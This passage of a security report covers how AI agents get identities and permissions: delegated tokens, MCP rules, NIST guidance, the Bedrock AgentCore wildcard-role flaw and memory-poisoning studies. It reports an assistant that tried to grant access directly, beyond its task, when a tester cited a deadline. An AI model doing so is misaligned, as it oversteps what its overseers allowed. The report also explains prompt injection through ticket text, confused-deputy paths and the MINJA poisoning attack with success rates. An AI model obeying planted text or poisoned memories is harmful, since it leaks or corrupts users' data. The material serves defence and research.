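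Often the team could also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. In some cases network restrictions stopped an agent from sending secrets out directly, but it still revealed them in the chat. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or what share failed, so the finding shows that companies make this mistake, but not how many. It recommends restricting each agent to named users, matching its permissions to those of the person invoking it, and keeping long-lived secrets out of its environment. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

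### Tokens that name the user and the agent

The remedy is to send the database, or any other system an agent uses, a credential that identifies both the person and the agent. This starts with giving each agent its own identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends this in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, which found that people routinely share their own passwords and keys with agents. SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, is one way to let each agent prove which program it is.

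The next step is to replace permanent keys with short-lived, narrow tokens. Anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it, and it often gives access to everything a service offers. An OAuth access token can carry an expiry time, a scope that lists the permitted actions, and an audience that names the system it's for. A thief who steals a five-minute token for reading tickets can do much less with it than with a database password.

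OAuth token exchange, which the standard RFC 8693 defines, then connects the person to the agent. In the help desk, the exchange would work like this:

1. A customer signs in, and the company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, gives the help-desk application a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant's software sends the authorisation server that token together with proof of the assistant's identity. The model never handles either of them.
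3. The authorisation server returns a new token for calling the operations agent. Its `sub` field (subject) names the customer, and its `act` field (actor) names the assistant.
4. The operations agent's software makes a second exchange before it calls the account system. The customer remains the subject, the operations agent becomes the current actor, and a nested entry records the assistant as an earlier one.
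5. The account system checks the token's signature, audience, expiry time and scope, and records the names in its log.

RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer. The receiving system can't tell the agent's actions from hers, so the company needs to choose the version that names both the agent and the customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly recommends putting the user's details into the agent's token, so that other services can apply that user's permissions without the agent holding the user's credentials.

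### What MCP requires

An MCP server often stands between an agent and the system that holds the data, so it receives one token from the agent and needs another for that system. Forwarding the agent's token instead is called token passthrough, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, forbids it. The client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that doesn't name that server as the audience. If the server calls another system, it must use a separate token from that system's authorisation server.

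These rules stop a token for one service from working at another, but they don't specify whose permissions the separate token should carry. An MCP server could check every incoming token correctly and then query the database through one service account for everybody. It would comply with the passthrough rule but still have the problem shown in the Supabase demonstration.

Developers had complained about this gap before. peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, noted that the June 2025 version forbade passthrough but gave no standard method for a server to authenticate to the systems behind it, so even official implementations couldn't follow the stated best practice. The next version, Model Context Protocol (2025), still left authorisation optional. It also specified that servers communicating with a client through a local program's standard input and output should take credentials from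 their environment. A server on a developer's laptop may therefore use whatever key the developer has put in that environment.

The July 2026 version tightened other parts of the process. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements. For example, a client must now check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response includes the server's identifier, and must not use its credentials for one authorisation server with another. Tabata stresses that none of the refinements is a new authorisation concept. They make it harder to trick a client into trusting the wrong party, but the company still decides how much an MCP server's own credential can do.

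### Whose permissions count

Even when a token names everyone involved, somebody has to decide how to combine their permissions. Suppose four actions are possible at the help desk:

| Action | Customer | Assistant | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: read the customer's tickets | Yes | Yes | No |
| b: send a reset link to the address on file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c: change the address on file | Yes | No | Yes |
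| d: restart a server | No | No | Yes |

The customer may do {a, b, c}, the assistant {a, b} and the operations agent {b, c, d}. The assistant passes the customer's request to the operations agent. If the operations agent uses its own permissions, anyone who can influence the request can try to make it do b, c or d. A stranger who has planted text in a ticket could have the address on file changed to his own, then ask for a reset link and take over the account. He could also have a server restarted, which neither the customer nor the assistant may do.

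The safer rule is to allow only what everyone in the chain may do, which means taking the intersection of their permissions:

{a, b, c} ∩ {a, b} ∩ {b, c, d} = {b}

The stranger can now trigger an unwanted reset link, but the link goes to the account's owner. Adding another agent to the chain can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so an agent can't gain privileges by calling a more privileged one.

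It's easy to leave the assistant out of the calculation. Intersecting only the customer's and the operations agent's permissions gives {b, c}, and c is enough to take over the account. This mistake is likely under RFC 8693, where the receiving system must base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the scope at each exchange, first from {a, b, c} to {a, b}, then to {b}. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to carry this narrowing along a chain of calls.

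Under the intersection rule, the assistant can obtain only actions it already has permission for, but it still needs the operations agent because permission to request an action can differ from the ability to perform it. In this example, b means that the assistant may ask for a reset link. It can't send the link itself because only the operations agent can present a token at the account system. In OpenSSH, the unprivileged child can likewise ask for a signature but never holds the private key.

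The rule also blocks some legitimate requests. A customer and the operations agent both have permission to change her address, but she can't do it through the assistant and would have to use the account page. This inconvenience results from keeping c away from an agent that reads strangers' text.

### Where correct tokens fall short

The Supabase demonstration shows the remedy's main weakness. The developer started the task and was entitled to see the whole database. A token naming the developer and the coding assistant would have given investigators an accurate record of who ran the query, but it would still have allowed the theft if both had broad permissions. The intersection rule applies only to the parties named in the token, which would not have included the customer who wrote the malicious message. The same problem arose in Now Assist when an administrator ran an agent on somebody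 else's ticket.

A narrower token would have helped. The developer had asked only for a list of recent tickets, so the token could have allowed only reading the ticket table. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can express permission for one action on one resource. But a person or program has to choose that permission before the assistant reads the tickets. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but leave the question open. Least privilege is easier to establish for a password reset than for a developer's assistant that may need any table during a day.

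Even a narrow token permits every harmful action within its scope. An agent with permission to send replies can send false ones, and an agent with permission to refund one customer can refund the wrong amount. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that nothing looks wrong because the application receives an authorised request from a valid identity. Harmful actions can also happen without an attacker. The Biometric Update article describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file access requests, but tried to grant the access directly when a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner.

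The article's solution is to make each user approval cover a single request. Before the assistant asks for access to a dashboard, the workflow shows the user the exact request. The workflow records the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, and the request system accepts a matching request only once. The assistant must not be able to press the approval button itself. This suits rare, important actions better than frequent ones, because people may stop reading prompts they see often.

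Overnight jobs run when no user is present to sign in or approve anything. MCP's July 2026 version clarifies how clients can get refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens and keep running after the user has left. But a refresh token is a longer-lived credential, and the software has to store it where the agent's tools can't read it.

If no user requested the job, there is no user permission set to intersect with the agent's. An operations agent that runs alone at night would have all of its permissions, {b, c, d}, even if its job is only to restart servers. The company can replace the missing user's permissions with a written mandate, such as {d}, and intersect that with the agent's. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) argues for such a mandate and a named sponsor who is responsible for the agent. It gives an invented example of an unattended purchasing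 agent that reuses a broad service account and changes suppliers' bank details. Only the mandate would have prevented that change, though a sponsor gives auditors someone to ask about it.

Some older systems can't read these tokens. They may accept only a user name and password for an account with access to everything, because their designers expected only a fixed program to use the account. A company can put a small program in front of the old system to hold that password, check each agent's token and forward only permitted requests. The program is then a deputy with more authority than its callers, as Hardy's compiler was. This arrangement is still a considerable improvement if the program accepts only a short list of structured requests, with no database queries or free text. The old system's log will show one account for everything, so the program also needs to keep its own log.

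### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is working on these problems through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The work began in February 2026 with a paper by Booth and colleagues, issued as a request for comments, which proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would include recording where prompts and other inputs came from. Such records could address the gap in the Supabase case, where the token wouldn't have identified the attacker.

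The request drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of the paper's co-authors. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his view that respondents disagree on whether to extend current standards or design new ones, and that more of them favour extending current standards. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

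*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. According to the principles, no single control can stop a confused deputy attack, so the defence combines delegation, least privilege, separate policies and access decisions that don't depend on a model.

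NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. In November 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and described the project as under consideration. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST has not yet published the practice guide, which will include tested example systems and instructions for building them.

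## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, where default roles covered every agent

An agent with its own identity can still have access to everything that belongs to other agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running AI agents. A tool that AWS supplied with it created a separate role for each agent, but each role gave access to the memory, code and tools of every other agent in the customer's account. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, calls this "Agent God Mode". Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for finding such problems.

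### How an agent gets permissions on AWS

AgentCore runs each agent under an IAM role called the execution role. A trust policy allows the AgentCore service to use this role. The agent's code receives temporary credentials for the role and uses them to call other AWS services. AWS checks each call against the role's permissions, regardless of the model's instructions.

The permissions are a list of policy statements. This one, in simplified form, lets a help-desk assistant search its own notes:

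| Part of the statement | Value |
|---|---|
| Effect | `Allow` |
| Action | `RetrieveMemoryRecords` |
| Resource | `memory/helpdesk-a1b2` |
| Condition | The namespace path matches `summaries/assistant/*` |

The action is the operation, here a search of memory records. The resource is one memory store, whose full identifier also includes its region and account number. The condition narrows the permission to one part of that store. AWS refuses any call that no policy allows, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A statement with the effect `Deny` overrides every `Allow`.

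An asterisk is a wildcard. If the resource ended in `memory/*` and the statement had no condition, the assistant could search every memory store in the account, including any created later. AWS advises using a wildcard only when the customer intends to allow every resource of that type.

### What the toolkit granted

The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line program that turns a developer's code into a running agent. It creates a runtime (the environment the agent runs in), a memory store, and a repository for the agent's container image, which packages the agent's code with the files it needs. If the developer doesn't supply an execution role, the toolkit creates one. According to *Runtime Permissions* in AWS's toolkit documentation, the role's name includes a code computed from the agent's name, so two agents with different names get two roles.

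Unit 42 found that these roles had wildcard permissions for four kinds of resource. An agent could read and write every memory store in the account. It could download every container image, including images for software unrelated to agents. It could run code in every code interpreter, a tool that executes programs an agent sends it. It could also invoke every other agent's runtime, so an agent with no sensitive permissions could send requests to one that had them.

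The agents did have separate execution environments. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine, with no shared state or file system. Unit 42 had earlier reported a way to bypass the code interpreter's sandbox, but Agent God Mode doesn't depend on that bypass. The compromised agent stays inside its own virtual machine and sends requests to AWS, which carries them out because the role permits them.

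The earlier definition of strict isolation misses this problem. A setup meets that definition if an attacker can't reach anything beyond the agent's own grants and its declared interface. A wildcard grants the agent access to every other agent's memory, so the setup passes. To catch the problem, the company has to read the role before applying the definition and check whether it meant to grant all of that access.

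### How the permissions combined

An attacker needed the memory store's identifier, as well as permission, to read another agent's memory. The identifier in Unit 42's test ended in ten apparently random characters, so it would have been hard to guess. But an agent needs the identifier to use its own memory, and Unit 42 found it in a file inside the agent's container image. Since every role could download every image, an attacker who controlled one agent could look up another agent's memory identifier, then read that agent's conversations or write false content into them.

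Each permission would have been less harmful alone. With access only to the images, the attacker could have obtained source code and the identifier, but AWS would still have denied access to the memory store. If the role had allowed access only to memory, the attacker would have had to get the identifier elsewhere. A reviewer who checked the role one line at a time could easily have missed the risk of combining the two permissions.

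Probably no one meant the identifier to be a secret. Tessl's *agents-harden*, a checklist for preparing AgentCore agents for production, classes memory identifiers as non-secret values that the platform may put in an agent's environment. That's reasonable when the role allows access to only one store. But with the wildcard, the identifier was the only remaining barrier, and the toolkit had left it in a file every agent could download.

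Each interpreter, by contrast, has its own IAM role. When an agent sends code to an interpreter, AWS checks whether the agent may use it, then runs the code with the interpreter's permissions. Suppose the help-desk assistant can't read the company's billing files, but the finance team's interpreter can. If the assistant has wildcard access to interpreters, it can send the finance interpreter a program that reads those files and returns their contents.

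This makes the interpreter a confused deputy with an unusually permissive interface. Hardy's compiler let a user choose only the name of an output file, but an interpreter runs whatever program the caller writes. An agent's effective permissions therefore include those of every interpreter it may use. Invoking a more privileged agent is less predictable because that agent's model has to act on the request, but the tests on handoffs between agents suggest that it often will.

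Unit 42's report shows the image download and the recovered identifier, but Unit 42 inferred the risks involving interpreters and runtimes from the permissions. The damage would therefore depend on what the interpreter was allowed to do and what else the customer had in the account. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* turns the finding into a repeatable test, with a malicious agent and a victim agent in the same account. Mitigant is also a security vendor, but its test makes it less likely that the problem was specific to Unit 42's setup.

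### Ten roles and ninety paths

Suppose a company has ten agents, each with its own role and memory store. Count one path for every case in which an agent can reach another agent's memory. The path from A to B is separate from the path from B to A, because the harm may differ. If all ten roles have wildcard access, each agent can reach nine stores besides its own:

n(n − 1) = 10 × 9 = 90

If each role names only its agent's own store, there are no paths. The table adds two cases that fall between these.

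| Ten agents, ten separate roles | Paths between agents' memories |
|---|---|
| Every role allows `memory/*` | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Every role names its agent's own store | 0 |
| Nine roles name their own stores, one allows `memory/*` | 9 |
| Every role names the same shared store, with no condition | 10 × 9 = 90 |

Every row has ten roles, so the number of roles doesn't show whether the agents are separated. Roles separate agents only if they give access to different resources. In the last row, every policy names an exact resource, so a search for wildcards would find none, but all ten agents can still read and write each other's notes.

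Unlike the shared service account in the Supabase section, separate roles with identical permissions allow a log to record which agent's role made a request. The company can also narrow each role's permissions later.

When roles use wildcards, the number of paths from one agent to another grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Going from ten agents to eleven adds 20 paths, and a hundred agents have 9,900. An attacker who takes over a small experimental agent in a company's main account can reach the memory of all the other agents there, a risk the developer who launched it may overlook.

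### AWS's reply

Unit 42 reported its findings in November 2025. The following January, AWS agreed that the automatically created roles don't follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

A default role that covers every agent is reasonable for an experiment. A developer trying AgentCore for the first time wants the agent to run, and a missing permission produces an error that may take an hour to understand. A wildcard does little harm in an account that contains only test agents and invented data. The toolkit also accepts a role the developer has written.

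These defaults are a problem because people keep what already works. AppSec Labs' *There is no safe starter kit* argues that development teams are rushing agents into production and want this kind of fast, ready-made setup, and it criticises AWS for responding with a note in the documentation. Mitigant also says that companies that missed the warning are exposed. Both arguments are about how people use defaults, and neither includes a count of exposed accounts.

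AWS's documentation gave customers some reason to keep the defaults. In September 2025, *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* marked the default way of launching an agent as recommended and "Suitable for production". The phrase described where AWS built and ran the agent, not the permissions on its role. But the launch command also set up the role, so a developer could easily have thought the phrase covered those permissions too.

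The defaults also didn't need to be so broad. The toolkit created the agent's image repository and memory store, so it could have limited the role to them by name without making setup less convenient for the developer. An agent that used another team's interpreter or called another agent would then have needed an extra permission, and somebody would have had to decide whether to grant it.

### What has changed since

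The fix that Unit 42 describes changed the documentation. AWS has since moved new projects to a different tool, the AgentCore CLI, which the starter toolkit's documentation page recommended by June 2026. The role printed on that page could still download images from every repository, although the page's advice for production showed how to limit a role to one repository.

The new tool didn't remove the need to write permissions by hand. In June 2026, AWS warned that the CLI's policies were also meant for development and testing and were unsuitable for production. According to Tessl's checklist, the role the CLI creates can use every foundation model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. This access can cost money, but it doesn't expose another agent's memory. A company that adopts the CLI also has to find and replace its old roles, because the CLI doesn't change existing agents'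 permissions.

By December 2026, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* offered a sample role much narrower than the one Unit 42 had found. It contained no permissions for memory, code interpreters or other agents' runtimes, so developers who needed them had to add them. It still allowed the agent to download every container image in its region of the account. The agent could not use an identifier found in an image to access another agent's memory, but it could still read source code and any passwords that developers had left in the images.

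The sample also let an agent obtain an access token by supplying a user's identifier, without proof that the user had signed in. On the same page, AWS advises denying that permission in production if the application has signed tokens for its users. If a developer copied the sample and ignored this advice, the agent could choose which user the token named, which would undermine the delegated tokens described in the Supabase section.

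### What a production setup requires

A production role has to name the resources its agent uses. The changes for the four kinds of resources that Unit 42 examined would be as follows.

| Resource | Role that Unit 42 found | Production role |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Every store | The agent's own store, or its own part of a shared one |
| Container images | Every repository | The agent's own repository |
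| Code interpreters | Every interpreter | The agent's own interpreter, with permissions no broader than the agent needs |
| Agent runtimes | Every runtime | None, or the named agents it has a reason to call |

Some agents have to share a store. AgentCore can divide a store into namespaces, which work like folders, and a condition in an agent's role can limit the agent to its own namespace. An example policy in AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* lets an agent search `summaries/agent1/` and the namespaces below it. Without the final slash, the policy would also match `summaries/agent10/`, so the first agent could read the tenth agent's notes. The example covers only searches, so the company also needs to restrict the operations that write records.

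*Multi-Agent Architecture with Process, Identity, and Namespaced Session Isolation* (Aggarwal, 2026) proposes the same combination for regulated fields such as finance. Each agent runs as a separate program with its own service account, and the agents share one session store in which each can reach only its own private data. One store is easier to run than ten, but a mistake in a namespace rule can expose one agent's data to another.

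A role's policy lists what an agent may reach, and a company can also attach a policy to a resource that lists who may reach it. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes these policies for runtimes, memory stores and gateways, which connect agents to their tools. Within one account, either policy can be enough to allow access to a memory store. If the operations agent's store has a policy that allows only the operations agent, an assistant with `memory/*` in its own role can still access the store, so the store's policy has to explicitly deny everyone else.

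Jinno (2026), in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, tested such a denial on a memory store that the toolkit had made. The policy blocked everyone except the agent's own role from 8 of the 18 memory operations that AWS lets customers control. AWS then refused a direct request made with Jinno's developer credentials, while the agent could still recall an earlier conversation. The test didn't include a second agent with a wildcard role, but the rule would apply to it too. The policy didn't cover creating records in batches, so another role with that permission could still have added memories.

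The denial on the store is especially useful against roles that somebody else creates later, such as a wildcard role a colleague sets up for an experiment, because it will still apply. Code interpreters aren't on AWS's list of supported resources, so the company has to limit access to them through the agents' roles. Tessl's checklist warns that permission to run shell commands in another agent's runtime is separate from permission to send it a request, and far more dangerous, because the caller gets that agent's files and credentials.

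One agent may also serve many users under the same role, so AWS can't tell from the role whose memory a request concerns. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced a way to check this. Requests for memory pass through a gateway, which compares them with the user's signed token, and a rule can limit each user to their own data. If the agent's role also allows direct access to the memory store, the agent can bypass the gateway.

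AWS puts these measures in a wider context in its Agentic AI Lens, a guide to designing agent systems. AWS's *Design principles* lists five for security:

- Treat all input as untrusted, including memory and messages from other agents.
- Give each agent its own identity and the minimum privileges for its job.
- Partition memory, tools and communication along trust boundaries.
- Put several safeguards between what an agent intends and what it does, with human approval for critical actions.
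- Keep testing the system's security, including with simulated attacks on several agents at once.

The toolkit's default roles gave each agent its own identity but far more than the minimum privileges, so they satisfied only half of the second principle. The Lens also states that "The agent itself is not a trust boundary", so the limits belong in IAM, not in the agent's instructions.

### The cost of many narrow roles

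It takes a few minutes to write one role that covers everything, but writing ten narrow roles requires finding out what each agent does, including tasks it runs only at the end of the month.

AWS's *Deployment roles* gives an idea of the work involved. It documents the permissions for deploying ABCA, a sample project that runs background agents. The developers first reviewed the code to work out which permissions the deployment needed. They then found 36 more actions in AWS's activity logs, and needed seven rounds of deployment to get the policies right. They had to split the result into three policies because AWS limits each one to 6,144 characters. They still kept a wildcard for all AgentCore actions because the deployment service's internal names for those actions differed from the public ones.

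That role deploys a whole system, so it needs many more permissions than an ordinary agent. But narrow roles for agents can fail for similar reasons. In *AgentCoreMemorySessionManager Requires access to all actor_id prefixes*, the developer ian-norris-ncino reports limiting an agent's memory access to one exact user identifier. AWS's own software library added prefixes to the identifier for some operations, so AWS denied those requests. Failures like this tempt developers to restore the wildcard.

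The AWS Lens warns against that habit in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, which lists among common mistakes expanding permissions after an error without checking whether the access was legitimate. It recommends IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that drafts a policy from logs of the actions an agent has used. This saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to check the draft, because a short log will miss rare tasks and a log from a compromised agent will include the attacker's actions.

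A permission boundary can limit the damage from such mistakes by capping the permissions a role can have, whatever policies are added later. tejaskash (2026), in *docs*, added a guide to permissions for the AgentCore CLI but marked mandatory boundaries as a future step. The CLI didn't yet attach boundaries to the roles it created, so requiring them would have blocked deployments. A reviewer of the change commented that "we really do require some crazy permissions atm."

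Resource-based policies add documents to maintain. AWS checks both an agent's runtime and its endpoint, the address through which callers reach it, so a company that shares an agent with another account needs a policy on each. Updating a policy replaces the whole document, so anyone who submits only the new statement deletes the old ones. Companies will also make mistakes like the one in AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies*, where one sample policy gives the agent's account number as 999999999999, although the rest of the example uses 555555555555.

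The work grows more slowly than the risk it removes. Doubling the number of agents about doubles the number of roles, while with wildcard access it would about quadruple the number of paths. The Lens recommends reviewing permissions every quarter, which still means 40 role reviews a year for ten agents and 800 for two hundred. Templates that fill in each agent's resource names can generate most of the role definitions, but an error in a template appears in every role.

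A company that can't do all of this at once can start with the most dangerous paths. Suppose five of its ten agents read text from strangers and the other five have powerful permissions. Of the 90 paths between their memories, 25 lead from the first group to the powerful agents, 25 lead back, and 40 stay within a group. Moving the powerful agents to a separate AWS account closes the 50 paths between the groups, even if every role keeps its wildcard, because AWS allows access across accounts only when policies on both sides permit it. The 40 paths within the groups remain until the company narrows the roles. If the help-desk assistant needs to call the operations agent, the company must permit that call in both accounts.

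## Shared memory, in two research studies

The AgentCore policies decide which agents can open a memory store. Companies have good reason to let several agents, or many users of one agent, share a store, because what an agent learned in one task can save work in the next. Two studies from 2025 examine the risks. In the first, an ordinary user corrupts other people's results through a shared store. The second attaches permissions to each stored item so that people with different access can use the same store.

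### What an agent remembers

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it has to supply any earlier information it needs. During a task, the software maintains session state, which includes the conversation so far, tool results and the steps the agent has taken. Long-term memory outlasts the session and may hold summaries of earlier conversations, facts about a user, records of past tasks, and documents the agent can search.

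The software usually writes an entry when a task ends. It saves the request and the agent's work on it, or has a model condense them into a short note. It also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a new request arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the closest stored entries, and copies a few of them into the model's input.

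Suppose the help desk's operations agent once fixed a mail delay by restarting a server, and its software saved a record of the fix. The next time somebody reports delayed mail, the record appears in the agent's input as an example to follow, and the agent will probably restart the server again. Records are kept for this purpose, but this also means a stored entry can work as an instruction while looking like a record of the agent's own past success. A false entry has no effect until a similar request retrieves it, perhaps months later.

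Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls memory "a persistent retrieval and instruction layer" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). He uses MemoryTrap, a now-fixed attack on the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, to show how one poisoned entry can spread across sessions, users and subagents.

The delay also makes these attacks hard to test for. Researchers at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. One of them writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that some attacks looked normal at each step and became apparent only in later interactions. So far these attacks appear mostly in research. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers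 don't yet use the technique widely.

### Poisoning memory with ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by a regular user who can only send queries and read the answers. Earlier attacks on agent memory assumed that the attacker could edit the store directly. The MINJA attacker can't open the store or alter anyone else's queries, but the attack does require all users to share one memory bank.

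The attacker picks a subject that another user will ask about, such as a patient, and a false substitute, such as a different patient. The attacker's queries look like normal requests but lead the agent to reason that it should use the second patient's data. The agent's software then stores this reasoning as a record of a past task. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the software retrieves the false records as examples, and the model may follow them and return the second patient's prescriptions.

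Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent, which they ran on two medical datasets, answers questions about hospital records by writing code. RAP shops on a simulated website, where the attack redirected purchases to a different product. They built the third agent themselves to answer multiple-choice exam questions, and the attack made it choose wrong answers whenever a certain term appeared. They tried nine pairs of a subject and a substitute in each configuration. For each pair, they mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, or 10 with 30 for the exam agent.

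In the table, injection success is the share of attack queries that made the agent produce the false reasoning. Attack success is the share of later questions about the chosen subject that the agent answered using the false reasoning.

| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU hospital records | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
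| RAP, shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Exam agent | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

The average success rate was 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 points for the medical and shopping agents, so a hospital that spot-checked answers about other patients would probably not notice the attack. It fell by 10 points for the exam agent.

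None of the ordinary queries in the experiment mentioned the chosen subject, which favoured the attacker because his records about it had little or no competition. Even unrelated records sometimes made the attack less successful. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success on the MIMIC-III records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the eICU records and above 95% for the shopping agent.

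### When honest records compete

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack on a memory that already held six honest records, two of them about the chosen patient. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success was 62% when the memory started empty and 6.67% when it started with the honest records. With Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 52.94% to zero, even though nearly all the injections still succeeded. Sunil and colleagues think Llama followed the pattern of the honest examples.

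The protection weakened when the software retrieved more entries for each question. With ten entries instead of three, and four attack queries instead of two, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% on Llama.

Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. Retrieval selects records that resemble the question, so the difficulty depends on how many legitimate records concern the same patient, and a newly admitted patient may have none. Their test also used smaller models, a single pair of patients and fewer attack queries than the original study, and it matched records by spelling instead of by meaning. The two studies are compatible if MINJA works best when the memory holds few legitimate records on the subject.

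### Checking entries before saving them

One defence is to check each query or entry before it reaches the store. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen the attack queries. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 261 of 270 medical attack queries but none of the 225 aimed at the shopping and exam agents. With a general prompt about any potential risk, it caught 244 of the 270 and 82 of the 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about the MIMIC-III records and 3 of 50 about the eICU records.

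Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based on fixed rules and a model's assessment, and saved only entries with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent saved nothing to memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. A second filter at retrieval would have let all 82 through because it relied on the same scores. In effect, the score measured how confident the model was in an entry, and a well-phrased false entry could get a perfect score.

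It describes an attack called EvoBreak, which works through several tasks and stored experiences that each look harmless alone. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack that also works on agents it wasn't designed for and remains effective against representative defences. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that the few dedicated defences mostly address attacks like MINJA and neglect false text that reaches memory through an agent's tools, which is how a help desk's tickets arrive.

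### Permissions attached to each memory

The second study deals with the opposite flow, in which shared memory gives people information they have no right to see. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with a private memory for each user and a shared memory for everyone. Each stored item, or fragment, has a permanent provenance record of the user who contributed it, the agents that helped produce it, the resources they used, and the time.

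Two graphs hold the permissions, which can change at any time. One links users to the agents they may call, and the other links agents to the resources they may use. When user u calls agent a at time t, A(u,t) is the set of agents that u may call, and R(a,t) is the set of resources that a may use. If agents A(m) and resources R(m) went into fragment m, the agent may read m only when

A(m) ⊆ A(u,t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a,t)

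So the user needs permission to call every agent that helped make the fragment, and the agent needs permission for every resource used to make it.

One of the tests simulated a company in which a financial analyst could call a finance agent and a decision agent, a market researcher could call only a market agent, and a strategy director could call all of them. In one example, the analyst asked for recommendations on selling smart home devices in countries with strict privacy rules. The write worked like this:

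1. A coordinating model chose the decision agent from those the analyst could call.
2. The decision agent answered, using its resources and any memories it was allowed to read.
3. A model condensed the exchange into notes, following one prompt for private memory and another for shared memory. The second prompt told it to remove details specific to the user.
4. The software added the provenance record to each note and saved it.

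The director later asked the decision agent for a growth plan on the same subject, which led to a read:

1. The software looked up the current permissions of the director and the decision agent.
2. It searched the director's private notes and the shared notes that passed the rule, and took up to 20 of the most relevant from each.
3. The analyst's note passed, because the director could call every agent and the decision agent could use every resource.
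4. The decision agent received the note with the question and used it in the plan.

The market researcher couldn't have received that note, because he had no permission to call the decision agent. If the company withdrew the director's permission, the rule would also exclude the shared note from her next request, without anyone having to edit the store.

The graphs don't link users to resources directly, so they don't stop a user from reaching a restricted agent's data through another agent. The analyst couldn't call the market agent or the logistics agent, but he could get the same data through the decision agent, which could use all of their resources. An administrator who grants access to an agent therefore has to consider everything that agent can read.

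The rule also wouldn't stop MINJA, because it checks whether the reader may see a fragment's sources but not whether the contributor should be trusted. MINJA's attacker is a legitimate user of the same agent and database as the victim, so his fragments would pass the check. The provenance record would at least help an administrator clean up afterward by finding everything that came from the attacker's account.

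### What sharing saved

Rezazadeh and colleagues counted calls to outside resources, such as searches of a knowledge base. In their first test, five users asked six agents questions about 609 news articles. Compared with separate memories, shared memory reduced these calls by up to 61% when half of the questions were common to all users, and by 59% when three quarters were. Accuracy averaged above 90% with shared memory and was slightly lower without it, so the main benefit was fewer calls.

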